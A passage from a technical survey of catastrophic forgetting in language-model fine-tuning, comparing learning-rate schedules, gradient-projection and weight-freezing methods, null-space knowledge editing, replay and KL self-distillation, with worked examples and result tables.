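| Qwen3 4B, low fixed peak | 65.8% | −1.5 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 83.3% | −9.0 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, low fixed peak | 69.5% | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 | −2.6 |

Qwen3 learned as much with FINCH as with standard training and avoided nearly all the damage. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite misconceptions, its score fell by 2.6 points instead of 13.9. For Llama 3, FINCH also greatly improved the average, but it only reduced the loss on MMLU from 3.6 to 2.6 points.

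The paper reports 93 percent less forgetting across both models and three kinds of training material. That figure adds up gains and losses, so an improvement on one test can cancel damage on another. Of the four general tests, MMLU comes closest to measuring factual knowledge, but its score change is also a net figure and doesn't show how many previously known facts the model lost.

The researchers also tried limiting the length of the gradient. Mild limits barely reduced forgetting, and strict ones mainly stopped the model from learning. One likely reason is that Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, so shrinking them all by the same factor hardly changes the step. FINCH changes the step itself, but some of its benefit may come from starting slowly, in which case a learning rate that rose on a fixed schedule might work nearly as well.

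### Can a low rate still teach the model enough?

Lin and colleagues recommend a low fixed learning rate because their models learned nearly as much with it. The FINCH paper reports that a low rate left its models 14 to 18 points short on the new facts. Training time explains part of the disagreement. The FINCH runs lasted at most five epochs, whereas Marek and colleagues trained until every model reached the same loss. The medical calculations may also have required less new information, since the models already predicted most tokens in the worked solutions confidently.

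The two papers also mean different things by a low learning rate. The FINCH experiments used no rate below 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate that caused damage in the medical experiment. The rate alone is a poor guide to safety when the data, batch size and length of training differ.

The FINCH paper also objects that, in the theory of Lin and colleagues, a lower learning rate does not necessarily reduce the total approximation error, because it reduces the error at each step but requires more steps. FINCH's own upper bound on total forgetting has a similar weakness, since it is proportional to κ times the number of steps. Neither theory establishes that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting, so the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

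### Models that trained for too long beforehand

Longer pretraining makes a model better, but it can also make the model easier to damage by fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3 percent worse on an instruction-following test and about 2 percent worse on standard benchmarks, which put it level with a version pretrained on half as many tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000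 for OLMo-1B.

Springer and colleagues then pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. Extra pretraining became harmful later at lower rates, but these rates often left the model worse at the new task. Even with the best rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

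Marek and colleagues attribute the greater forgetting in long-trained models to a lack of spare capacity. But Springer and colleagues produced the same pattern by adding random noise to the weights. Noise contains nothing for the model to learn, so competition for capacity can't be the direct cause of that damage. A model with less spare capacity may still be more sensitive to noise because more of its knowledge depends on the exact value of each weight.

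Rofin and colleagues attribute most of the disturbance to how the learning rate falls during pretraining. At a constant rate η, the curvature in the steepest direction tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, the value at which steps stop making progress. Lowering the rate lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply, so fine-tuning starts with a larger curvature h. The formula for distance depends only on the product ηh, so doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

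SmolLM3's developers held the learning rate constant for most of the 3-billion-parameter model's pretraining and lowered it only near the end, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the falling rate from that of the number of tokens. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate began to fall, as did forgetting after fine-tuning.

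Springer and colleagues' experiment with small models complicates this explanation. They lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, yet longer runs still produced more fragile models. Longer runs do spend more steps at low rates, so the falling rate may still have contributed. Marek and colleagues also have evidence that limited capacity is not the only cause. Among models of the same size and with the same loss on English, those pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less when they learned Spanish. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that proving the cause would require repeating part of a model's pretraining with a different learning-rate schedule.

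## Measuring the conflict in real gradients and removing it from the update

According to the gradient rule, a model will forget the old facts whose gradients conflict most with the new material's gradient. Yang and colleagues tested this on five language models, then changed the training step to stop it from harming the old answers.

They used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA (medical exams), ARC-C (school science) and CSQA (common sense). For each model, they put the questions it answered correctly in an old set and trained it on the rest for 25 epochs. On MMLU, Qwen 1.5B started with 877 right answers and 678 wrong ones. With plain gradient descent, it learned 168 of the 678 but lost 188 of the 877. With LoRA, it also learned 168 and lost 176.

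### Which old questions the models forgot

For each old question, Yang and colleagues took the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the new questions. Among the old questions with negative dot products, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model forgot a larger share of the most negative third, though the gap varied widely.

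| Model and benchmark | Forgotten, least negative third | Forgotten, most negative third |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3B, CSQA | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MedQA | 20.6% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3B, MedQA | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| Llama 1B, ARC-C | 6.6% | 100% |

For Qwen 7B on MMLU, each third contained 333 questions, so about 1,000 of the model's 1,101 old questions had a negative dot product, meaning they conflicted with the new ones to some degree. The model forgot mainly those that conflicted strongly.

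The ranking doesn't fully separate conflict from fragility. When the model only just gets a question right, the prediction error and gradient are large, which makes any negative dot product more negative. Almost any further training could also make the model get such a question wrong. A stricter test would compare questions that the model answers with equal confidence. The ranking also leaves out old questions with positive dot products, so it can't show whether agreement between gradients protects them.

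*Geometry Conflict* (2026) instead measured the cosine, which ignores the gradients' lengths, in language models trained on several tasks in turn. The lowest cosine had a moderate rank correlation with performance on the old tasks (0.46, where 1 means identical rankings). Opposing gradients were most common in the weights that control where attention goes. Palit and colleagues found that those weights contributed little to the common shift, so the damage may occur elsewhere.

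Llama 1B got 316 of 1,270 ARC-C questions right, about as many as it would have by guessing among four options. Its "old knowledge" may have been mostly lucky guesses, in which case the model had little to forget.

### How many weights conflict, and how strongly

Yang and colleagues report that typically 50 to 75 percent of a model's weights are conflicting, meaning that their old and new gradients have opposite signs, and the rest are collaborative. If the signs were unrelated, about half of the weights would conflict by chance. In the three Qwen models the share was 47 to 58 percent, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the product of the old and new gradients at each weight is more informative.

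| Model and benchmark | Conflicting weights | Sum of their products | Sum for collaborative weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, CSQA | 47.1% | −3,276 | +2,703 | −573 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 50.4% | −1,242 | +710 | −532 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MedQA | 57.9% | −3,186 | +567 | −2,619 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 65.9% | −64,263 | +2,116 | −62,147 |

In Qwen 3B on CSQA, the old and new gradients conflicted at a minority of weights, but the sum of their products over all weights was negative because the conflicting products were larger in magnitude on average. The collaborative weights, where the two gradients agreed, canceled more than four fifths of the harm.

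The total was negative in all 20 combinations, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. The new set contains only questions the model got wrong, so the right answer is never the option the model preferred. A model can reduce its loss on the whole set by learning to avoid its first choice, which is the wrong strategy for the old questions.

One of their larger runs suggests that something like this happened. They merged the four benchmarks and trained Qwen 1.5B until it had learned 95 percent of the new questions. It then got 91.7 percent of the old ones wrong. Random guessing would have gotten roughly 75 to 80 percent wrong, so the model did worse than if it had simply lost the knowledge. Multiple-choice questions make this more likely because they all share the same few answer letters. The conflict between ordinary new facts and old ones may be weaker.

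### Projecting the update away from old gradients

If a new gradient conflicts with an old one, we can subtract the conflicting part and train with the rest. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced a method that does this, known as GEM. GEM keeps some examples from every earlier task and recomputes each task's gradient on them at every training step. If the new gradient has a negative dot product with any of these old gradients, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that has no negative dot product with any of them. Finding that vector is a small optimization problem, with one unknown per old task instead of one per weight, but computing all the old gradients at every step is slow.

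Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduced this cost by averaging. Each step of A-GEM works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of new examples.
2. Draw a random batch of stored old examples and compute their average gradient, g_ref.
3. If g · g_ref is zero or positive, train with g as usual.
4. Otherwise, train with g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref.

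In the earlier example with two weights, the old gradient was (1, −2) and the new one (1, 2). Their dot product is −3, and the old gradient's dot product with itself is 5. A-GEM therefore adds three fifths of the old gradient to the new one:

(1, 2) + 0.6 × (1, −2) = (1.6, 0.8)

This vector is perpendicular to the old gradient, so the step doesn't change the old loss to first order. Its dot product with the new gradient is 3.2, compared with 5 for the full update, so the step keeps 64 percent of the progress on the new fact. A cruder option is to freeze the second weight, where the two gradients have opposite signs, and train only the first. With η = 0.1, the three steps compare as follows.

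| Step | Direction | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 2) | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| Projection | (1.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.32 |
| Freezing the conflicting weight | (1, 0) | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With plain gradient descent and a single old gradient, projection always makes at least as much immediate progress on the new fact as freezing. This is because the progress lost under either method equals the squared distance between the modified update and the original gradient, and projection gives the closest update that doesn't raise the old loss. Freezing makes less progress on the new fact but lowers the old loss.

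GEM keeps the loss on each old task from rising, while A-GEM constrains only the average loss across old tasks, so one old fact can get worse if others improve enough. GEM's stricter rule may also block a step that would have lowered the average old loss. Using a separate constraint for every old fact in a language model would require computing a gradient for each fact at every step.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on small image classifiers. In one experiment, a network learned 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes through each version, accuracy on the earlier versions fell by 40 points under ordinary training and by 2 points under GEM. Storing more images improved GEM's results on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where average accuracy rose from 48.7 percent with 200 stored images to 65.4 percent with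 5,120.

### Storing directions instead of examples

Sometimes the old examples are no longer available when the new training begins. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, stores gradients instead of examples. After the old training ends, it computes the gradient of the right answer's score for each of a number of old examples. It then converts these gradients into mutually perpendicular directions and removes any component along them from later updates.

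Using the gradient of the score rather than the loss matters for well-known facts, because the gradient of their loss is close to zero. In the store with two weights, a and b, from the discussion of capacity, training on the new fact alone ruined the old fact's score, although the weights (1, −2) would have fitted both facts. At the starting point, (1, 0), the gradient of the old loss is zero, so A-GEM has nothing to project against and leaves the first step unchanged. The old score is just a, so its gradient is always (1, 0). OGD removes that direction from the update, so a stays at 1 and b falls until the new score is right, at b = −2. It reaches these weights without using the old fact again.

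In a deep network, the stored directions become inaccurate because the gradient of an old score changes as the weights change. Farajtabar and colleagues assume that this gradient stays about the same near the old solution, and found that large learning rates made OGD perform worse. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD is robust to forgetting when the kernel stays fixed, but they stress that changes in the kernel matter a lot in practice. The kernel is unlikely to stay fixed during fine-tuning on unknown facts.

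OGD only partly protected old learning, even in a small network. Farajtabar and colleagues trained such a network to recognize digits under five different scramblings of the pixels, one after another. With OGD, its final accuracy on the first scrambling was 79.5 percent, compared with 60.6 percent after ordinary training, 85.5 percent with A-GEM and 93.2 percent when it kept training on all the earlier data.

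Storage is a more basic obstacle in language models, because each stored gradient has one entry per weight. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, at four bytes per entry, each gradient takes 6 gigabytes, and the 200 that Farajtabar and colleagues used for digits would take 1.2 terabytes. OGD also removes a component whether it would harm or help the old fact, so it prevents helpful transfer as well as interference.

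*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a more compact record. In a single layer, each example's gradient is an error multiplied by the layer's input, just as an update in the single-grid store is an answer direction multiplied by a key. The method, GPM, therefore collects the inputs each layer receives on old examples, stores the few directions that account for most of their variation, and subtracts any component along those directions from new gradients. If an old input lies entirely within the stored directions, the update doesn't change the layer's output for it.

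Projection slows learning most for the new facts that would otherwise do the most damage, because their keys overlap most with the protected ones. Suppose GPM protects Milan's key and the model is learning about Bergadena, whose key has an overlap of 0.7 with it. The part of Bergadena's key that is perpendicular to Milan's has a squared length of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so each step moves Bergadena's own scores only 51 percent as far as it would without projection. For the invented beetle, with an overlap of 0.05, each step moves the scores 99.75 percent as far. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) relaxes the rule by ranking the stored directions by importance and letting some of the update through along the less important ones.

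### Freezing the conflicting weights

Yang and colleagues propose a training method for language models, called Collaborative Parameter Learning, that uses the cruder option from the two-weight example. At each step, it multiplies the old and new gradients for each weight and leaves the weight unchanged if the product is negative. With Adam, it uses Adam's update in place of the new gradient.

When the researchers computed the old gradient from all the old questions they later tested, none of the five models forgot any of those questions on the four benchmarks. In the clearest comparison, Qwen 1.5B trained with Adam learned about 95 percent of the new MMLU questions with or without freezing. It forgot 23.1 percent of the old questions without freezing and none with it.

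They also compared the method with seven others on Qwen 1.5B, using plain gradient descent. EWC and MAS penalize changes to weights that matter for old material, and MoFO and WSC select or consolidate the weight updates.

| Method | MMLU learned | MMLU forgotten | MedQA learned | MedQA forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 21.4% | 27.1% | 46.5% |
| EWC | 24.2% | 20.3% | 23.4% | 36.8% |
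| MAS | 24.7% | 22.8% | 26.1% | 45.6% |
| MoFO | 24.7% | 20.3% | 27.4% | 47.2% |
| WSC | 17.0% | 11.0% | 16.1% | 20.4% |
| GPM | 24.4% | 17.4% | 27.0% | 45.2% |
| OGD | 18.9% | 0.7% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| A-GEM | 19.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| Freezing conflicting weights | 24.8% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 0.0% |

OGD, A-GEM and freezing nearly eliminated forgetting, and the other methods did much worse. The test probably used a reduced version of OGD, because its peak memory use was 20.6 gigabytes, the same as A-GEM's. That is only enough to hold the model, its current gradient and about one stored gradient.

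The model also learned 25 to 75 percent more new questions with freezing than with A-GEM, according to the counts for the four benchmarks (the paper's abstract gives 20 to 48 percent). This is surprising because a single frozen step should make less progress than a projected one. On ARC-C the model learned more with freezing than with ordinary fine-tuning, 163 questions against 104, although freezing only removes part of the update. Effects that build up over many steps or different step sizes could explain this, since Yang and colleagues chose among three learning rates according to the size of the gradient. With Adam the gap on ARC-C almost vanished, at 323 questions against 320, so freezing may speed up learning only in the slow runs with plain gradient descent.

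The perfect retention is less surprising because, to first order, every step with freezing lowers the average loss on the old questions, as in the two-weight example. The model in effect keeps training on the old questions while it learns the new ones, and the researchers tested it on those same old questions. Freezing didn't eliminate forgetting on two sets of open-ended arithmetic questions, where the model had to produce an answer instead of a letter. The number of forgotten questions fell from 41 to 7 in one set and from 14 to 5 in the other.

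Yang and colleagues counted collaborative weights, the ones the model is allowed to change, before and after training to check whether the model would run out of them. After training on MMLU, the number for MMLU fell by 12 percent, but the numbers for the other three benchmarks rose by 13 to 21 percent. Whether a weight conflicts depends on the two sets of questions and on the model's current state, so the group of harmful weights is not fixed.

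Freezing needs only the sign of each entry in the old gradient, so the researchers stored each entry in one byte instead of four. Peak memory was 16.3 gigabytes, and an epoch took 2,928 seconds, compared with 3,508 for A-GEM. Freezing still takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning because it also computes a gradient on the old questions.

### Null-space projection in knowledge editing

The best-known use of projection for facts in language models is in knowledge editing. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from an existing editing method called MEMIT, which calculates the weight change that would make a layer give new outputs for the edited subjects' keys. AlphaEdit restricts that change to the null space of the old keys, meaning the directions perpendicular to all of them. If P is the matrix that removes everything outside the null space, then

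(W + ΔW P) k_old = W k_old

for every old key, however large ΔW is. As a stand-in for the model's knowledge, Fang and colleagues collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They computed P once and reused it for every edit.

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, made in batches of 100, Llama 3 8B preferred the false CounterFact answers it had been taught to the original ones in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, scores on six general language tests held steady through 3,000 edits. But on questions about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, the model's score fell from 89.5 percent to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 percent with MEMIT.

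Under the equation, the outputs for the old keys don't change at all, but this requires a null space that hardly exists. As Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit*, the old keys usually span every direction in the layer's input space, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the old keys have only small components along it. Each edit then changes the old outputs slightly, and the changes add up. Over 2,000 edits, Liu and colleagues found that the total change was often larger than with MEMIT. Their version restores a penalty on changing the old outputs and also protects earlier edits, and it kept working through 10,000 edits.

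In *FisherEdit* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues (not the group that studied freezing) question whether the projection does much. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's default cutoff, so P removed almost nothing. Switching off the projection alone barely changed the results. Most of the protection came from a penalty on the size of the weight change. MEMIT's formula lacks that penalty, so comparing it with AlphaEdit doesn't isolate the effect of projection. Lowering the cutoff strengthened the projection and protected neighboring facts better, but many edits failed. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) attributes such failures to the same cause as in the Bergadena example, where little of the update remains because the edited key lies largely in the protected directions.

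Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, found that a penalty on distance in weights did little for ordinary fine-tuning. The two results can both hold, because an editing method solves for the whole weight change at once, and *FisherEdit* reports that a weak penalty makes that solution unstable. Gradient descent with small steps doesn't have that problem, so the penalty is less useful there.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits and then made more edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, no better than choosing at random between two answers. GPT-J had almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits, for reasons they could not determine, while Llama 3 8B recovered only partly and its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3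 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

### Protecting knowledge that nobody has listed

Each of these methods needs some record of the old knowledge, and it protects only what the record covers.

| Method | What it keeps | What it tries to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Examples from each old task | A higher loss on any old task |
| A-GEM | Old examples | A higher average loss on old examples |
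| OGD | One gradient per old example | A change in the score of any stored answer |
| GPM | Main directions of each layer's inputs | A change in the layer's response to those directions |
| AlphaEdit | One projection matrix per edited layer | A change in the layer's output for old keys |
| Freezing | Old examples, plus one sign per weight | Any weight change that raises the average old loss |

Fang and colleagues concede that a language model's full knowledge is hardly accessible. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new product facts, for example, can check a few thousand old facts at each step but not the millions of others that the update might disturb.

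The usual reply is that a sample of the old facts may be enough, because facts share features and protecting some protects others. Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen 1.5B by computing the old gradient from half of the old questions and measuring forgetting on the other half. They also tried replay, which mixes the available old questions into the training data.

| Benchmark | Forgotten, ordinary fine-tuning | Forgotten, replay | Forgotten, freezing |
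|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.0% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| MedQA | 50.4% | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| ARC-C | 10.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| CSQA | 22.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

By their calculation, freezing reduced forgetting by 59 to 82 percent. It also beat replay on every benchmark and let the model learn more of the new questions. These are the paper's most useful results for judging the method because they concern old questions that the training never used. The test conditions were still favorable, because both halves of the old questions came from the same benchmark and had the same format. If part of the damage comes from a habit of avoiding the first choice, any sample of multiple-choice questions would help correct it. Half of the old medical questions may be much less useful for predicting what will happen to the model's knowledge of French literature.

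The protection can be narrow. In another experiment, they wrote four prompts for each question, used two in training and tested the model on the other two. Only the wording around the old questions changed, yet the model forgot 98 MMLU questions with freezing, compared with 263 with ordinary fine-tuning. A list of old facts would therefore also have to cover the ways people ask about them.

A developer could choose a sample of old facts whose subjects resemble the new ones. Interference grows with key overlap, so these facts should need the most protection. If the new facts are about invented Italian towns, a sample of facts about a few thousand real towns might protect old knowledge better than 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia. This suggestion follows from the experiments on overlap, but the studies of projection and freezing did not test it. A sample chosen this way would also miss damage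 that spreads through shared wording or through a common shift towards the new answers.

Another approach tries to make gradients agree before any conflict arises. Riemer and colleagues add a reward for agreement to the training loss. For two examples i and j, the model minimizes

loss(i) + loss(j) − α (g_i · g_j)

where α sets the strength of the reward. Calculating the gradient of this expression directly would require second derivatives, which are expensive. Their algorithm approximates it by taking a series of small steps on single examples, some current and some stored, and then moving the weights only part of the way from where they started to where the steps ended. The aim is for the model to share weights between examples that help each other and to separate those that don't, including examples it hasn't met yet. The method still needs a small memory of old examples, and the reward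 can only reflect the kinds of example in that memory.

Yang and colleagues leave open how best to estimate the old gradient without the old questions. One possibility is to replace those questions with text that the model generates from its existing knowledge.

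## Training methods that keep the old signal present

Ordinary fine-tuning damages old facts partly because its loss depends only on the new text. One remedy is to add a second loss that depends on the model's old behavior:

total loss = loss on new facts + λ × loss on old behavior

λ sets the strength of the second part of the loss. The gradients of the two parts add with the same weighting, so every step combines a push from the new facts with a pull back towards the old behavior. Projection and masking instead remove part of the gradient from the new facts.

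### A pull that grows with the drift

A common choice for the second loss is the KL divergence between the probabilities of a frozen copy, made before fine-tuning, and those of the model being trained. Its gradient with respect to the model's scores is the model's current probabilities minus the copy's. These are identical at the start, so the gradient is zero and this loss has no effect on the first step. As training on new facts shifts the old answers, the difference grows, and the loss pushes the model more strongly back toward the copy's probabilities.

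In the single-grid store described earlier, with Italy and Greece as the only answers and a learning rate of 0.5, Milan's margin is 4.6, which gives Italy a probability of 0.99. Training on each invented Greek place reduces that margin by 0.35. At each step, a KL penalty on the Milan question with λ = 1 raises the margin by the amount of probability Italy has lost. The two effects balance when Italy's probability has fallen by 0.35, to 0.64, and the margin is about 0.6. With λ = 2, the margin settles at about 1.5. With λ = 0.3, the penalty can never restore 0.35 per step, so enough training on Greek places would change the answer to Greece.

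The probability of a well-known answer hardly changes at first as its margin shrinks, so the penalty stays weak until most of the margin is gone. As the model learns the new facts, their gradients shrink and the penalty's gradient restores the margin. This example includes Milan in the penalty, but nobody can include every old fact, so the choice of text for the penalty matters.

### Replay with text the model writes itself

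Developers of open models rarely publish the training text that others would need for replay, but a language model can generate something like it. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and have it generate text from only a start-of-text marker. In a small test, they taught a model with 2 million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill. Replaying examples that the model had generated before each new task prevented the loss entirely.

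In one experiment, researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. A KL penalty on replayed text led to the least forgetting, and replaying generated text worked as well as replaying real pretraining text. Using next-token training on the replayed text instead was only slightly less effective.

When the model generates the replay text, next-token training and KL training against the frozen copy have the same gradient on average, but next-token training is noisier. Suppose the frozen copy gives "Italy" a probability of 0.8 at some point in a text, and the model hasn't changed yet. The KL gradient for Italy's score is zero. The next-token gradient is −0.2 when the generated text continues with "Italy" and 0.8 when it doesn't. These average to zero over many texts, but each one moves the weights even though the model still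 matches the frozen copy.

When the replayed text comes from another source, the average gradient is no longer zero. If that text continues with "Italy" only half the time, the average is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so replay itself lowers the score for "Italy". The KL penalty avoids this because it uses the text only as context and takes its targets from the frozen copy.

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language, and measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU, CSQA and ARC-C. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered that average. A KL penalty nearly eliminated the drop, whether applied to text the model had generated or to substitute text from the training data of OLMo 3, another open model. Next-token training on the substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay.

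Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, also found that the source of the replay text matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B Instruct on a mixture of 17 percent medical questions and 83 percent general instructions, which served as replay, using next-token training throughout. The original model averaged 39.0 on four general tests. When the replay came from public instruction sets, the average fell to between 35.9 and 38.8, depending on which of eight sets they used. The average was 39.2 when they replayed instructions that Llama had generated, paired with the best of several models' answers.

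When Llama wrote the answers too, one per instruction and without filtering, the average was 38.8, no better than with the best public set. The small advantage over that set therefore came from choosing better answers. Ding and Wang report no run without replay, so their results don't show how much forgetting any of the replay sets prevented.

Replay adds computation to each step, though Marek and colleagues usually made the replay batch only a quarter the size of the main one. It can also save time. In their English and Spanish experiments, replay let a model train at a high learning rate without the forgetting that such a rate usually causes, so the model reached the target loss on Spanish sooner. This stops working when a model has too little spare capacity, as described earlier.

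### Self-distillation on the fine-tuning text

Kaplan and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty without any replay text. They compare the model with its frozen copy on the fine-tuning examples themselves:

loss = next-token loss + λτ² × average KL(copy ‖ model)

The average is over the tokens in the batch. The temperature τ divides the scores before they become probabilities, and values below 1 give more weight to the most probable tokens. The experiments used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

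The researchers made the copy used for the penalty after one epoch of training on known facts alone, when the model had learned the answer format but no new facts. Copying the original model worked worse, because the penalty then also held back learning of the format. Copies made later had already lost some old facts.

In the main experiment, self-distillation cut the fall in held-out accuracy from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. With the two larger models, held-out accuracy ended at about 95 percent instead of 85 to 86. Accuracy also ended higher on MaybeKnown facts, which the model knew less reliably, at 58 percent instead of 43 in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

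The penalty covers the new questions too, where the copy's answers are wrong. With τ = 1, the combined loss on a new question is lowest when

model's probabilities = (correct answer + λ × copy's probabilities) ÷ (1 + λ)

where "correct answer" stands for a list with 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. With λ = 1, training therefore aims to give the new answer a probability of about one half, instead of pushing it towards 1. If Greece starts at 0.001 and Italy is its only rival, Greece's relative score has to rise by 6.9 to reach one half, but by 9.1 to reach 0.9. At τ = 0.5 the target is about 0.63, which takes a rise of 7.4. Less of a push reaches old facts with similar keys.

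The same formula suggests that the method is poorly suited to teaching facts that contradict old ones. If the copy gives the old answer a probability close to 1, training with λ = 1 and τ = 1 leaves the old and new answers almost equally likely, and a larger λ keeps the old answer more likely. At τ = 0.5, the two are almost equally likely when λ = 2. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that were unknown to the model.

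Ordinary fine-tuning used the same known facts and still damaged the held-out ones, so having old facts in the batch isn't enough. The copy's probabilities also record how plausible each wrong answer was. To see which of these probabilities mattered, the researchers fine-tuned on 10,000 name-like places and applied the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3, as it did with the full penalty. A penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect.

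With self-distillation, the model's vectors for old subjects drifted by about 5 percent, about as much as after training on random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the penalty suppresses interference, which acts on the scores of competing answers.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning sets do not consist of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies. They kept the settings for self-distillation unchanged. They used another language model to judge Qwen's replies to 200 instructions against reference replies, and tested Qwen with 229 questions on facts it had known before this training. The table also includes a run in which they trained only the attention layers.

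| Method | Replies preferred | Old facts correct at the end | Points below the best accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 |

The differences in preferred replies are close to the noise, since the untrained model's score varied by two points between tests. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached the best accuracy on old facts, 86.9 percent, after three epochs and lost its advantage only in the last two. Stopping early would have protected those facts about as well as either method, though the replies scored best after four epochs.

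### Penalties on the weights

A penalty on changes to the weights also grows as the model drifts, so it might seem to do the same job. The simplest version adds the squared distance from an earlier copy's weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes the penalty stronger for weights that mattered more to the old material:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ F × (new weight − old weight)²

F is the average squared slope of the old loss for that weight. Kaplan and colleagues compared these methods in their main experiment, using the best setting they found for each.

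| Method | Old facts correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Squared distance from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Strengthening EWC raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9 percent, but the model then learned only 44.4 percent of the new ones.

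Suppose an old answer's score is the sum of two weights, a + b. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the score unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases it by 2. A penalty on squared distance from the old weights is the same for both changes, since that distance is 2 in each case. EWC also gives both the same penalty, because it treats each weight separately. A KL penalty on that question is zero for the first change and can be positive for the second. A weight penalty strong enough to prevent the harmful change will also block harmless ones that the model could use to learn.

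EWC was also at a disadvantage because calculating F properly requires the original pretraining text, and the researchers instead estimated it from known facts in the training set. The model already answered these confidently, so their slopes were probably small and may have been a poor guide to which weights the facts depended on.

### Training only some of the layers

Freezing part of the network sets the corresponding entries of the update to zero, which removes their terms from the dot product with an old fact's gradient. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-weight model, it answered 93.1 percent of held-out old facts correctly, compared with 78.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. It learned only 1 percent of the new facts, though it did learn the answer format and answered 94.6 percent of the known training facts correctly.

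Training other parts gave results in between. When only the matrices that bring information into the feed-forward layers were updated, the model learned 24 percent of the new facts and kept 88 percent of the old ones. When only the matrix that carries information out of those layers was updated, it learned 9 percent and kept 92 percent. The more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost, so freezing seems to protect old facts mainly by preventing new learning.

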